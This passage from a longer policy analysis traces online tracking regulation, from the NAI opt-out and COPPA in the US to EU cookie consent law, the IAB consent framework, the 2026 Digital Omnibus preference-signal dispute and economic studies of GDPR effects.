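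The proposed law was milder than this quarrel suggests. It would have let companies comply by following approved industry principles, and the FTC thought there was "a good case" that the NAI's would qualify. Congress would then have required every network to offer an opt-out, and written into federal law the existing default of tracking people unless they opted out. This early rule might have lasted too, which is a reason to regret Congress's failure to act in 2000 less.

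Congress had still passed no general online privacy law by June 2001, when Timothy Muris became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission under President George W. Bush. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) granted that a law could give consumers confidence and spare companies fifty sets of state rules, but said it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation". His best evidence was the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which had just led banks to mail customers large numbers of privacy notices that hardly anyone could understand. He also doubted that online shops should face stricter rules than offline ones, and wanted better figures on costs now that the internet was growing more slowly. He promised to enforce existing laws with 50% more resources.

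The same day, Anthony (2001) replied in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda* that Muris had not justified changing course and that the private sector as a whole was still failing to regulate itself.

Muris's doubts about notices were reasonable, but they were an argument for a better kind of law. He proposed one for telephone sales in the same speech, a national "do not call" list that would let people refuse telemarketing once instead of company by company. The list opened in 2003, and privacy advocates later borrowed the idea for a browser setting called Do Not Track. Muris wanted further study of web tracking, but waiting can lead to a better-informed rule only if somebody eventually writes one.

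Timing explains only part of why children got a privacy law and adults did not. The FTC asked for the children's law two years before it asked for one covering adults, when the industry was smaller and the White House was sympathetic. But the case for protecting children was also easier to make, because nobody could expect a young child to compare privacy policies and choose another site. The commissioners split over a law for adults because they disagreed about how far the market could protect them, and an earlier vote would not have settled that.

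### What the opt-out did

To opt out under the NAI's system, a person visited its website, ticked a box for each network, and received a cookie from each one recording the refusal. Clearing cookies also deleted the opt-outs, and some anti-spyware programs cleared cookies automatically, so the system worked worst for people who took other steps to protect themselves.

It also failed in simpler ways. The World Privacy Forum's *The National Advertising Initiative* describes tests in which the opt-out page often set only some of the cookies a user had asked for. On some standard combinations of browser and operating system, more than half of the attempts failed, although results varied too much for the testers to give an overall rate. The NAI estimated that people visited the page about a million times in 2006, but it did not publish how many succeeded in opting out.

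Companies also left the scheme, as the FTC had predicted. Dixon counts twelve members in November 2000, five a year later, and two in 2002 and 2003, so the scheme no longer covered most of the industry. She argues that companies lost interest once the threat of a law faded. The dot-com crash also contributed, because several founding members closed or merged.

Enforcement became harder for outsiders to see. The NAI had hired TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy policies, to handle complaints. In 2002 TRUSTe published how many complaints it received and what they were about. From 2003 it reported only the complaints it had resolved, from 2005 it gave only their total, and from September 2006 it published nothing specific to the NAI. TRUSTe was also an associate member of the NAI in 2005.

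Even a working opt-out promised less than most people would assume, because it covered behavioural ads but not the tracking behind them. In the example, a reader who opts out stops seeing trail shoes on the weather page, but the ad server may keep logging the visits. By 2011 the NAI's membership had recovered, and Stanford researchers examined 75 of its members that year. More than half of those tested left tracking cookies in place after a user opted out, according to Hunton's *Stanford University Study Finds Online Tracking May Continue Even After Opt Out*. The findings were preliminary, and the companies were not necessarily breaking the NAI's guidelines, which contained no commitment about tracking, according to Inside Privacy's *Preliminary Results Reported from Stanford Tracking the Trackers Study*.

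The same gap appeared in a second programme, the Digital Advertising Alliance, which trade groups began in 2009 under pressure from the FTC. *Tracking the Trackers* (Hernandez, Jagadeesh and Mayer, 2011) notes that the alliance's members, too, only had to offer an opt-out from the ads. In February 2009, almost nine years after the FTC first asked for a law to back up the NAI, Commissioner Jon Leibowitz warned that the industry might be facing its "last clear chance" to show that self-regulation could work (quoted in CDT's *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur*).

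### A consent rule for children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires opt-in consent, which a parent gives or refuses for the child. It works in four steps.

1. **Coverage.** COPPA applies to websites and online services directed at children under 13, which the FTC judges from features such as subject matter, characters and music. It also applies to a general-audience service that has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13.
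2. **Consent.** The company must tell a parent what it intends to collect and obtain "verifiable" consent, for example through a signed form or a credit card payment.
3. **Control.** The parent can review the information, have it deleted and refuse further collection. The company may not make a game or contest conditional on more information than it needs.
4. **Enforcement.** The FTC and state attorneys general can sue. Companies may follow an industry code instead of the detailed rules, but only if the FTC has approved the code.

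The FTC's detailed rules took effect in April 2000, and companies immediately complained about the cost. Swindle cited press reports that small sites had stopped serving children, and one lawyer's estimate that her clients would spend $60,000 to $100,000 a year on compliance. The first fines were smaller than that estimate; Muris listed penalties of $30,000 and $35,000 in 2001.

The "actual knowledge" test shaped the wider internet more than the consent forms did. COPPA applies to a general-audience website if the company knows that a user is under 13. The company knows this if a child enters a birth date that makes her eleven, but it may not know if the site never asks, however many children use it. A large service could therefore avoid the law cheaply by not asking for ages, or by asking and turning away anyone who admitted to being under 13. It could instead obtain parental consent, but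 for free services this rarely repaid the cost. In *COPPAcalypse?*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the consent requirement a de facto ban on collecting personal information from the audiences of free children's content.

Most large services chose to bar children under 13, who could get around the rule by entering an earlier year of birth. When danah boyd and colleagues surveyed about a thousand American parents in 2011, more than half of those with twelve-year-olds said that their child had a Facebook account, and most of these parents had helped to create it. Congress had meant COPPA to give parents control over their children's data, but many parents helped their children pose as teenagers, whom the law doesn't protect.

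### YouTube and the cost of compliance

YouTube, which Google owns, required its account holders to be at least 13, but Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of Americans aged 8 to 12 watched it.

Google's salespeople told toy brands that YouTube was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11 against top TV channels", while the company told video makers that it had no users under 13, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and New York Attorney General Reach 170 Million Settlement Against Google*. The FTC used such sales claims as evidence of actual knowledge, so a company that had kept quiet about its young audience would have been harder to sue.

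In September 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million and to stop collecting personal information from viewers of children's videos. From January 2020, video makers had to label their videos as "made for kids" or not, and software checked the labels. On children's videos, YouTube turned off personalised ads for viewers of all ages worldwide, along with comments, notifications and personalised recommendations. It could still show contextual ads.

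To measure the settlement's effect, Johnson and colleagues followed 5,066 leading American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. Before the settlement, 697 of these had made only children's videos, 3,772 had made none, and 597 had made both kinds. They compared the change in the children's channels with the change in those that made no children's videos. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes influences common to both groups, such as seasonal dips. It assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the settlement.

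According to the published version of *COPPAcalypse?*, children's channels produced 18% less content and received 20% fewer views. The share of original rather than recycled material fell by 9%, manual captions by 28%, and viewers' ratings by 9%. Production and viewing became more concentrated in the biggest channels. Lost income is the most likely reason for the cuts. One creator showed the researchers that its ad prices had dropped by 73%.

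These numbers show real losses, but they don't isolate the effect of ending behavioural advertising. YouTube removed personalised ads and personalised recommendations on the same day, and the study can't separate their effects. YouTube also went further than the law may have required, since COPPA's rules allowed some personalisation of content. Some advertisers may have moved their money to the comparison channels, which would exaggerate the effect, though the study also checked its result for output using children's channels from the previous year as the comparison. But the sample leaves out channels that shrank too much to stay in the top 100,000, which would make the effect look smaller. The study doesn't estimate the value of the children's privacy, and a fifth fewer views is not obviously bad for the children.

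Late enforcement explains part of this disruption. The rule that YouTube broke had been in force since 2013, and children's channels had relied for six years on income that depended on YouTube's violation. Even so, most of them continued to make children's videos, with contextual ads.

### What the FTC could revise and what it could not

Congress passed COPPA early, when presumably few companies depended on tracking children and YouTube did not yet exist. Its clearest advantage over the NAI's principles was that no company could resign from it. It stayed in force through the years when Washington had lost interest in online privacy, and it bound new companies as they appeared. The FTC could also impose larger fines over time, from $35,000 in 2001 to the $170 million that Google paid.

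The original rules still missed the practice that mattered most to advertisers, which was tracking browsers by cookie number. They covered names, addresses and similar details, but a cookie number only if a company had connected it to such details, so an ad server could follow a child as browser 7301 without asking a parent. Congress had allowed the FTC to add other identifiers to the list, and in 2013 the FTC added "persistent identifiers", including cookie numbers that recognise a user across different websites. It made an exception for a service's internal operations, which include contextual ads and limits on how often a person sees the same ad, a use of cookies that Merriman had defended in 1997.

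In 2025 the FTC amended the rules again. Companies now need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. A parent can therefore let a child play a game without letting the company share the child's data with advertisers. The amendments also extended the rules to biometric data, such as fingerprints and voiceprints, and barred companies from keeping children's information indefinitely.

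The FTC could not change the age of 13 or the actual-knowledge test, because Congress had written both into the statute. The test still makes enforcement laborious. FTC officials said in 2019 that enforcing the law against YouTube in court would have required proving what the company knew about each channel. Labelling children's videos helps only if their makers do it honestly and carefully. Mondaq's *FTC Puts Content Creators on Notice in $10 Million COPPA Settlement* reports that Disney later paid $10 million over children's videos it had failed to label correctly. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for a bill that would have extended protection to everyone under 17 and made it harder for companies to claim they didn't know a user's age. The House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

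## Europe's cookie consent rule and the attempts to replace it

The European Union adopted its Data Protection Directive on 24 October 1995, before DoubleClick existed and while engineers were still debating alternatives to Netscape's cookie. No company's revenue yet depended on following people between websites, so the rule was early in the strict sense. The directive applied to any use of personal data and required a company to have one of six legal grounds for it. One was consent. Another, called legitimate interests, let a company use the data without asking unless the person's own interests or rights outweighed the company's.

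These principles did little to limit cookies. The directive covered data about an "identifiable" person, and an advertising network that knew a reader only as browser 7301 could argue that it held no such data. Governments had three years to write the directive into national law, and several missed the deadline. In February 1999 a working party of national data protection regulators recommended that browsers not store or send persistent identifiers by default. The IETF's standard had included a similar default two years earlier, and browser makers were free to ignore both. Europe's law predated its online advertising industry, but hardly anyone enforced it against tracking cookies while the industry was small.

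### From a right to refuse to a duty to ask

The first EU rule written with cookies in mind is Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law on privacy in electronic communications. According to Tomíšek's *Cookies and EU Law*, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed the directive in 2000 without this provision. In November 2001 the European Parliament voted to require consent before a website stored a cookie. Advertisers campaigned against the idea, and national governments would accept only a weaker rule. The 2002 text required websites to explain their cookies clearly and offer users a right to refuse them, an opt-out like the one American advertising networks had accepted in 2000.

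Article 5(3) applies whenever someone stores information on a user's device or reads what is already there, whether or not the information is personal. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by arguing that an identifier such as 7301 is only a number. The rule also covers fingerprinting scripts that read a device's settings. The 2002 text made two exceptions, for storage needed to transmit a communication and for storage "strictly necessary" to a service the user had asked for, such as a shopping basket.

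In 2009, as part of a large package of telecommunications law, the EU replaced the right to refuse cookies with a requirement of consent. This formally turned an opt-out rule into an opt-in rule. But the explanatory text before the articles still referred to "the right to refuse" and stated that users could express consent through browser settings. Thirteen of the 27 governments then declared that they still interpreted consent as a right to refuse.

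An EU directive sets a goal, and each government writes its own law to meet it, so this disagreement carried over into national laws. The Netherlands adopted the stricter reading in 2012, and its public broadcaster responded by blocking visitors who refused cookies. The British regulator gave companies a year to comply and then, just before the year ended, announced that it would accept implied consent. Germany kept a 2007 statute that allowed companies to build profiles under a pseudonym until the user objected, and did not pass its own cookie consent rule until 2021.

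Browser settings might have spared websites the need to ask for consent. In 2010, however, the regulators' working party decided that a browser's default acceptance of cookies did not count as consent, because a person who has never seen the setting has not agreed to anything. The reasoning was sound, but the law did not oblige browser makers to change the default or to ask users themselves. The duty fell on websites and advertising companies, and the easiest way to meet it was a strip of text telling visitors that they accepted cookies by continuing to use the site. Legislators had never asked for this early consent banner, but it resulted from a law that required consent and left every website to collect it separately.

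### What counts as consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in May 2018, applies directly in every member state. It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a "clear affirmative action". Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. A company must be able to prove it has consent, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The ePrivacy Directive takes its definition of consent from general data protection law, so the new definition applied to cookies immediately.

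In October 2019, the EU's Court of Justice settled what this meant for cookies. Planet49, a German company, had run an online prize draw in 2013. Its entry page had a pre-ticked box that allowed an analytics service to set cookies and follow the entrant's browsing for advertising. A federation of German consumer organisations sued. The court ruled that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, because nobody can tell whether a person who leaves it ticked has agreed or failed to notice it. The rule applied whether or not the cookie held personal data. The court also required websites to tell users how long cookies lasted and whether other companies could read them.

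The court reached the same answer under the 1995 definition of consent as under the GDPR's. Banners that treated continued browsing as agreement had therefore probably been unlawful since the 2009 amendment took effect, and websites had used them for most of a decade. Europe had a strict law but tolerated a looser practice, which companies and users came to expect.

Regulators later turned to the design of the banner. In January 2022 the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook, because their sites let people accept cookies with one click but made them take several steps to refuse. Google added a "Reject all" button in Europe a few months later. In September 2025 the same authority fined Google another €325 million, partly over cookies set when people created accounts. These cases show that a regulator can make a large company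 change its banner, although it has to act against each company separately.

### How one click reaches hundreds of companies

A news site may sell its advertising space through an automated auction with hundreds of possible bidders, and it cannot show a separate banner for each of them. IAB Europe, the advertising industry's European trade association, launched the Transparency and Consent Framework to address this in April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply. The framework works in four steps.

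1. **Registration.** An advertising company joins a central list and declares the purposes for which it wants data, such as building a profile or measuring an ad.
2. **Question.** The website installs software from a consent management company. This software displays the banner and lists the registered companies, often behind a link.
3. **Recording.** When the visitor clicks, the software turns the answer into a string of characters. The string encodes a yes or no for each purpose and each company, and the browser stores it.
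4. **Passing on.** When the page offers advertising space, the website sends the string along with the request for bids. Each company that receives it looks up its own entry to see whether it may use the visitor's data.

If the reader of the article about running injuries clicks "Accept all", the string records a yes for several hundred companies, most of which the reader has never heard of, and the ad server is allowed to read the cookie containing 7301. If the reader refuses, the string records noes instead. The string can't stop a company from reading the cookie after a refusal, so the system depends on companies obeying it.

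Many websites seem to ignore a user's refusal of cookies. Bouhoula and colleagues (2024), at ETH Zurich, built software that clicked through the cookie notices of about 97,000 websites popular in the EU and compared the cookies it received with the choices it had made. Of the sites that offered a way to reject cookies, 65.4% probably went on collecting data after the software refused. This figure is an estimate because the software had to infer each cookie's purpose and will have misjudged some.

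The framework has also been in legal trouble for years. In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000. The authority found that the consent string was itself personal data, that IAB Europe shared legal responsibility for it, and that the framework's explanations were too vague for users to know what they were accepting. IAB Europe appealed, and in March 2024 the Court of Justice agreed that the string is personal data when someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an internet address. The court also agreed that IAB Europe is jointly responsible for the recording of users' choices, but held that this does not automatically make it responsible for what companies do with the data afterwards. In May 2025 a Brussels court annulled the original decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the main violations and the fine.

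It took seven years from the framework's launch to get those rulings, and the industry still uses a revised version of it. The penalty was trivial compared with the trade the framework supports. The framework was also an unusual form of self-regulation, because the industry built a system through which companies claimed to comply with a law, rather than writing a rule to head one off.

### The same question, very different answers

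*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) measured how much the design of a consent notice affects whether visitors accept tracking. Over several months soon after the GDPR took effect, the researchers showed more than 80,000 visitors to a German website notices that varied in position, wording and the choices offered. Visitors responded most often to a notice at the lower left of the screen. More of them accepted tracking when the notice offered a plain yes or no than when it asked about each category or company separately. Highlighted buttons or pre-ticked boxes also raised acceptance considerably. If every choice were switched off at the start, as the GDPR's principle of data protection by default implies, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would have allowed third-party cookies.

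*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined the consent banners that the five leading consent management companies supplied to 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom. Only 11.8% of these banners met a minimal reading of European law, under which consent had to be explicit, rejecting had to be as easy as accepting, and no box could be ticked in advance. The researchers then showed common banner designs to 40 people as they browsed. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while adding detailed choices to that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the banner blocked the page or sat at its edge made no clear difference.

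The second experiment was small and its participants knew they were being studied, so its exact percentages are less reliable than those from the German site. But both experiments support the same main conclusion, and advertisers' interest in banner design suggests they believe it too.

The 0.1% figure does not measure how many people want tracking, just as the low rejection rate of the early cookies did not show that users welcomed them. According to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*, the Austrian privacy group noyb estimates that manipulative banners get consent rates of up to 90%, while only 3% to 10% of people truly want to be tracked. Even if noyb's second figure is too low, a procedure that can produce almost any consent rate between zero and 90% is a poor way to find out what people want.

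### Eight years on a replacement

The Commission had seen the problem before either experiment appeared. In January 2017 it proposed an ePrivacy Regulation, which would have applied directly in every EU country and moved part of the decision into the browser. Browsers would have had to offer a setting that stopped third parties from storing or reading information, and to ask users to choose a setting during installation. The Parliament went further in October 2017, when it wanted browsers to block tracking by default and websites to obey the preference a browser sent them.

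National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, took four years to agree on their version of the proposal. The version they agreed on in February 2021 no longer included the browser provision. Talks with the Parliament then stalled, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. By then, people associated European privacy law mainly with the banner. In *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, Dachwitz (2026) blames massive industry resistance for the failure of the binding signal.

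In the meantime, Germany's government tried a national version, creating a legal framework for "consent management services", programs that store a person's choices and pass them to websites. The digital ministry then wrote detailed rules that let websites ignore those choices. Dachwitz reports that the federal data protection commissioner had certified only one service by June 2026. It is hard to see why anyone would install or build such a program when websites can ignore it.

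Tomíšek makes a more basic criticism, that both the existing directive and the proposed regulation rely too heavily on consent. Even if consent requests were better designed, users would still have to judge what hundreds of unknown companies will do with their data. A law could instead forbid some uses outright or allow harmless ones without consent.

### A preference signal in the Digital Omnibus

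The Commission tried again on 19 November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data, cookie and AI rules. Two new GDPR articles would have changed the rules on cookies.

Article 88a would have moved the rule on personal data stored on people's devices from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR. It would have required websites to let visitors refuse with a single click and to wait six months before asking again for the same purpose. A short list of uses, such as counting a site's own visitors, would have needed no consent.

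Article 88b would have required websites to obey a preference signal, a machine-readable message indicating whether the user accepts tracking. Users would have set their preferences once, in a browser, an operating system or a digital identity wallet, but could still have consented to tracking by a particular website or for a particular purpose. News media would have been exempt because the Commission did not want to endanger their advertising income. Websites would have had two years to comply and large browser makers four.

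This would have given the browser a job that the 2009 law had left to websites. Unlike Do Not Track, an earlier browser setting that advertisers ignored, it would have been legally binding on companies. Similar messages already have legal force in California and several other American states. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) describes a more detailed European design, developed at the Vienna University of Economics with noyb and other groups, that can carry consent to named companies for named purposes.

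### The quarrel over the signal

The EU's data protection regulators backed the signal in February 2026, though they opposed other parts of the package. In early June academics from several European universities argued in an open letter that the present system fails the people it is supposed to protect and that the signal is technically feasible. On 10 September a coalition of 19 consumer groups, digital rights organisations, businesses and academics asked EU institutions to restore Article 88b, which the Council had dropped. Its members included noyb, the European Consumer Organisation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The coalition disliked most of the Digital Omnibus but called the signal the only simplification in it that would benefit people rather than companies.

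EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, supported the signal but asked legislators to write the substance of both articles into the ePrivacy Directive instead. That directive protects all information on a device, while the GDPR covers only personal data. EDRi feared that splitting the rule between the two laws would bring back disputes about which information is personal. Article 5(3) had avoided that dispute over browser 7301.

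On the other side, Google asked the Commission to delete Article 88b, calling it a "proven-failed architecture" (quoted in Heer, 2026, *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*). If Google meant Do Not Track, the comparison is weak, since that signal failed when companies chose not to honour it. In a joint statement, the software industry association BSA and others opposed "centralized consent" and complained that the exceptions to consent were too narrow.

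Media associations raised a more serious objection, telling EU institutions that the restrictions were "disproportionate and unworkable", according to Agence Europe's *European media associations call for changes to consent model in Digital Omnibus*. They feared that browser makers would come between publishers and their readers, and that the plan would strengthen existing gatekeepers. They also thought the exemption for news media was too weak to keep the sector viable. The restrictions could still affect an exempt news site, because an advertising network can show a trail-shoe ad beside an article only if it knows that the reader visited the shoe shop. If the shop has to obey the reader's refusal, the network has less to sell on the news page.

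The fear of gatekeepers also has a basis. Google sells advertising and makes the most widely used browser, and whoever designs a browser's preference screen can influence what people choose. A law would need to control the screen's wording and default setting as well as the message the browser sends. Still, Google wanted the article removed, which suggests it did not expect to gain from this power.

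The best-known estimate in the debate comes from *Gone in one click*, a study that Implement Consulting Group produced for Google in March 2026. It predicted that browser-level consent would reduce consent rates by at least 60% to 65% and cost European businesses €40 billion to €50 billion a year in revenue from advertising. According to PPC Land, the study based its estimate of lost consent on what happened when Apple made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking, and drew on academic work showing that contextual ads sell less per euro spent than personalised ones. It also estimated that every further 1% fall in the consent rate would cost €600 million to €800 million a year.

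noyb called the figures far-fetched and said the study had assumed a central off switch that the Commission never proposed. The total also seems too high for another reason. When one shoe seller loses a customer because it cannot find her with an ad, she may buy shoes from a competitor, so the losses of individual advertisers do not add up to a loss for business as a whole. And the forecast is awkward for the industry even if it is correct. It implies that most of the consent collected through banners would disappear if people could give one lasting answer in their browser. Some of those people might happily accept tracking on a site they value but refuse it in general, and would never return to the settings to make an exception. But it is difficult to treat their present clicks as an informed choice worth protecting.

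### How the Council dropped it

*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) reports that the Council's drafts had dropped the move into the GDPR by 21 May 2026. Ambassadors discussed cookies on 8 June, and a week later a Council working group examined a text that no longer contained the signal. The public learned of the change when Politico published the text soon afterwards.

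Governments gave their reasons in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026). Poland welcomed the deletion, arguing that the signal went beyond simplification, that nobody had worked out how it would operate, and that it could concentrate consent in the hands of a few large technology companies. Poland preferred to exempt more low-risk uses now and study newer privacy technology later. Denmark was "very supportive" of the deletion, and Czechia also supported it. Spain said it understood the reasons but asked the Commission for a new proposal, with a proper impact assessment and without excessive delay.

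Germany also wanted an impact assessment and submitted fourteen questions for it, covering the financing of journalism, competition with large platforms, audience measurement, jobs and how a waiting period would affect the number of banners people see. Germany had reason to ask, because the Commission had not published the kind of study that normally accompanies a change of this size. Czechia pointed out, however, that the Commission had prepared an assessment for the regulation it proposed in 2017, although technology had changed since. The Council could have kept the signal in its text while asking for new evidence, but it removed the signal first, so the existing system will continue while anyone gathers that evidence.

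The Council did not agree on the rest until the autumn. Germany held up a vote at the end of September while pressing for a wider exemption from the GDPR, and ambassadors met on 7 October but failed to agree. They settled the Council's position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The table compares this position with the Commission's proposal.

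| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law containing the cookie rule | GDPR, for personal data on people's devices | ePrivacy Directive |
| Preference signal | Websites must obey it; news media exempt | None |
| Wait before asking again after a refusal | Six months | Four months |
| Uses that need no consent | Four | Six |
| Test for those uses | "Necessary" for the purpose | "Solely related to and strictly necessary for" it |

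Under the EU Council's text, cookies would need no consent for six purposes: transmitting a communication, providing a service the user asked for, counting a site's own audience, measuring audiences for the media, technical security, and measuring contextual advertising (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*). The Commission had not proposed the exemption for measuring contextual advertising. Czechia had asked in June for an exemption for contextual advertising, and Denmark had regretted that there was none.

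The exemption for contextual ads is narrow. A car site could measure how well a car ad performed on its pages, but the measurement could not involve profiling, other websites or the user's earlier visits. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, says the exemption also covers cookies that cap how often an ad appears. In 1997, DoubleClick's Merriman defended counting viewers and limiting repetition, and the Council's rule would allow a limited form of each without permitting profiles.

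This part of the Council's position does show some learning. Harmless uses would no longer need a banner, and contextual advertising would gain a small advantage over behavioural advertising. Spain nevertheless warned in June that the exemption for audience counting was too loose, because it required websites to anonymise only the final statistics and left the raw records open to misuse. Spain had also asked for a definition of fraud prevention, so that companies could not use the term as a pretext for monitoring people continuously. Rudl expects the Council's plan to remove some banners but make tracking somewhat easier.

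The position would keep the consent banner for behavioural advertising. If a reader refused tracking on a news site, that site could ask again after four months, and every other site could still ask separately. Germany wanted to shorten the wait to three months, with exceptions that would let some services ask sooner.

### Who gains from the banner

Several groups have reasons to keep the banner, even though it annoys nearly everyone who sees it. Websites and advertising companies gain most, because they write the question and can test which colours, buttons and wording produce the most consent. If noyb's figures are even roughly right, many of the people who click "Accept" would refuse under a neutral design. Consent management companies sell the banner software and would lose business if browsers handled consent instead. Google gains as an advertising seller and also avoids being required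 to build the consent signal into its browser.

European publishers benefit too, but their position is weaker because they depend on large advertising companies for part of their income, and they worry that any change will leave them with less. Their influence with governments helps explain why Germany and France, which have no advertising company of Google's size to defend, warned about the signal's economic effects.

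Users also benefit, because they can refuse tracking on many large sites with one click, which was rarely possible before the French fines. The banner is therefore better than the silent tracking of the 1990s for people with the patience to use it, but people who just want to read the page benefit least.

In 2001, advertisers fought a rule that would have made websites ask users for consent to cookies. Twenty-five years later, some of the same companies defend the consent banner because they have learned how to get users to agree. This is good evidence that badly designed rules persist, although the flaw here was less the demand for consent than the choice of who had to obtain it. The long delay before enforcement also mattered, because regulators could have rejected implied consent when the first banners appeared.

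The Parliament can still restore the signal. The two members leading its work on the package disagree about its direction. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, quotes Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, as refusing any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party calls for real deregulation. They must sort through more than 1,500 amendments. noyb, which campaigns for the signal, graded over 1,000 of these in *Ranking* and judged that 248 from Salla's group would weaken privacy.

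The Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate a final law with the Council only after that. Under the Commission's timetable, large browser makers would have until 2031 to build the signal if the Parliament restores Article 88b, the Council concedes, and the law takes effect later in 2027.

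## What European privacy rules did to the advertising market

Studies of earlier European privacy rules can help check forecasts of what a preference signal would cost. Economists have examined the national laws of 2003 and 2004 that implemented the first ePrivacy Directive, and the GDPR, which began to apply in May 2018. Advertisers already relied on tracking when these rules took effect, so the studies can show what a late rule costs an established industry. They also test the common warning that privacy rules strengthen the largest firms because smaller rivals cope with them less well.

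### Weaker ads after the first cookie laws

In *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, Goldfarb and Tucker (2011) used surveys that a market research company had run for advertisers between 2001 and 2008. The surveys covered 9,596 banner campaigns and 3.3 million people. In each campaign, the company showed the ad to about half of a target group and showed the rest a placebo, usually an ad for a charity. It then asked both groups how likely they were to buy the product. The gap between their answers measures how well the ad worked.

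In France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, seeing an ad raised the share of people who intended to buy by 3.0 percentage points before the new laws and by 0.2 points afterwards. In the comparison countries (the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Mexico), the effect barely changed, from 1.6 to 1.7 points. After adjusting for differences between campaigns, Goldfarb and Tucker estimated that the European laws reduced the effect of an ad by 65%, or 1.71 points from aTotal of 2.63. An advertiser would have needed 2.85 times as many ads to persuade the same number of people.

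The weaker response to ads seems to come from a change in European websites, not from Europeans growing tired of banner ads. Europeans responded to ads on foreign websites as much as before, while foreigners responded less to ads on European websites.

Ads lost effectiveness mainly on sites where a visit reveals little about the visitor. On news and other general sites, the estimated effect of an ad dropped from 5.8 points to about zero. On travel, parenting and other specialist sites, it dropped from 2.2 to 1.3, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

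The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The 2002 directive was only an opt-out rule, yet the raw figures suggest that ads on European sites almost stopped working. Goldfarb and Tucker did not know which campaigns had used tracking or how far tracking fell, though they report that some firms read the ambiguous law cautiously and limited their data collection unless they had consent. Their standard error is compatible with a fall of anywhere from 0.3 to 3.1 points. They calculated that a similar fall in the United States could cut annual spending on display ads from $8 billion to $2.8 billion, but called such figures "worst-case" scenarios because prices and budgets would adjust.

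### Fewer vendors, and a larger share for Google

A typical website loads code from many outside vendors, which sell its ads, count its visitors or host its videos. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) counted these vendors on 27,303 popular websites. Their software visited each home page up to 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, appearing to the sites as a user in France.

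The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' percentage market shares. A market split evenly between two firms scores 5,000 on this index, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The researchers could not see revenue, so they defined a vendor's market share as its share of all links between websites and vendors.

| Change since just before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
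|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site | −15% | about 0 |
| Advertising vendors per site | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, all vendors | +17% | +1% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

When websites cut vendors, they mostly cut small ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google's in 98.9% of cases. Concentration fell by 6% among vendors other than Google and Facebook, but rose overall. The overall rise was about as large on sites without consent software as on sites with it, which suggests that websites rather than their visitors favoured the big vendors.

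Sites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share, perhaps because the maximum fine depends on a company's worldwide revenue.

The overall effect had faded by December, partly because regulators weren't enforcing the law. They issued no fines over website cookies until the end of 2020. The study's software never clicked on a consent banner, so it counted vendors that sites contacted before getting consent, which the Irish and Dutch regulators considered unlawful. Some of the recovery may also be ordinary growth. Vendor use had risen by about 6% in the year before the GDPR, so a return to the old level could hide a lasting reduction. The study has no comparison group to settle this, because the law also changed how sites outside Europe behaved. Its most reliable result is therefore the drop in the first week.

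*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, likewise found that Google gained market share while most vendors lost it. The warning about large firms was right about the direction of the change, but the lasting effect on advertising was modest, at least to the end of 2018. Google's platform already reached 78% of the sites in the sample before the GDPR applied. The US has no general privacy law, yet in April 2025 its Justice Department won a case against Google for illegally monopolising advertising technology.

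### The users who remained visible

*The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2022) uses data from a company that places ads on travel websites around the world. It compares sites in major European countries with sites in countries where the GDPR did not apply, before and after May 2018. The number of cookies the company saw fell by about 12.5% on the European sites. But the remaining users became 8% more "trackable", meaning the company was more likely to see the same cookie number again.

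The most likely explanation is that the GDPR removed misleading records left by people who were already protecting their privacy. A reader who deletes all cookies every evening gets a new identifying number each day, so the company's log shows many visitors who seem to come once and never buy anything. Under the GDPR, the same reader can refuse the cookie and disappear from the log. The numbers that remain mostly belong to people who return, so advertisers can see more clearly which ads led to a purchase.

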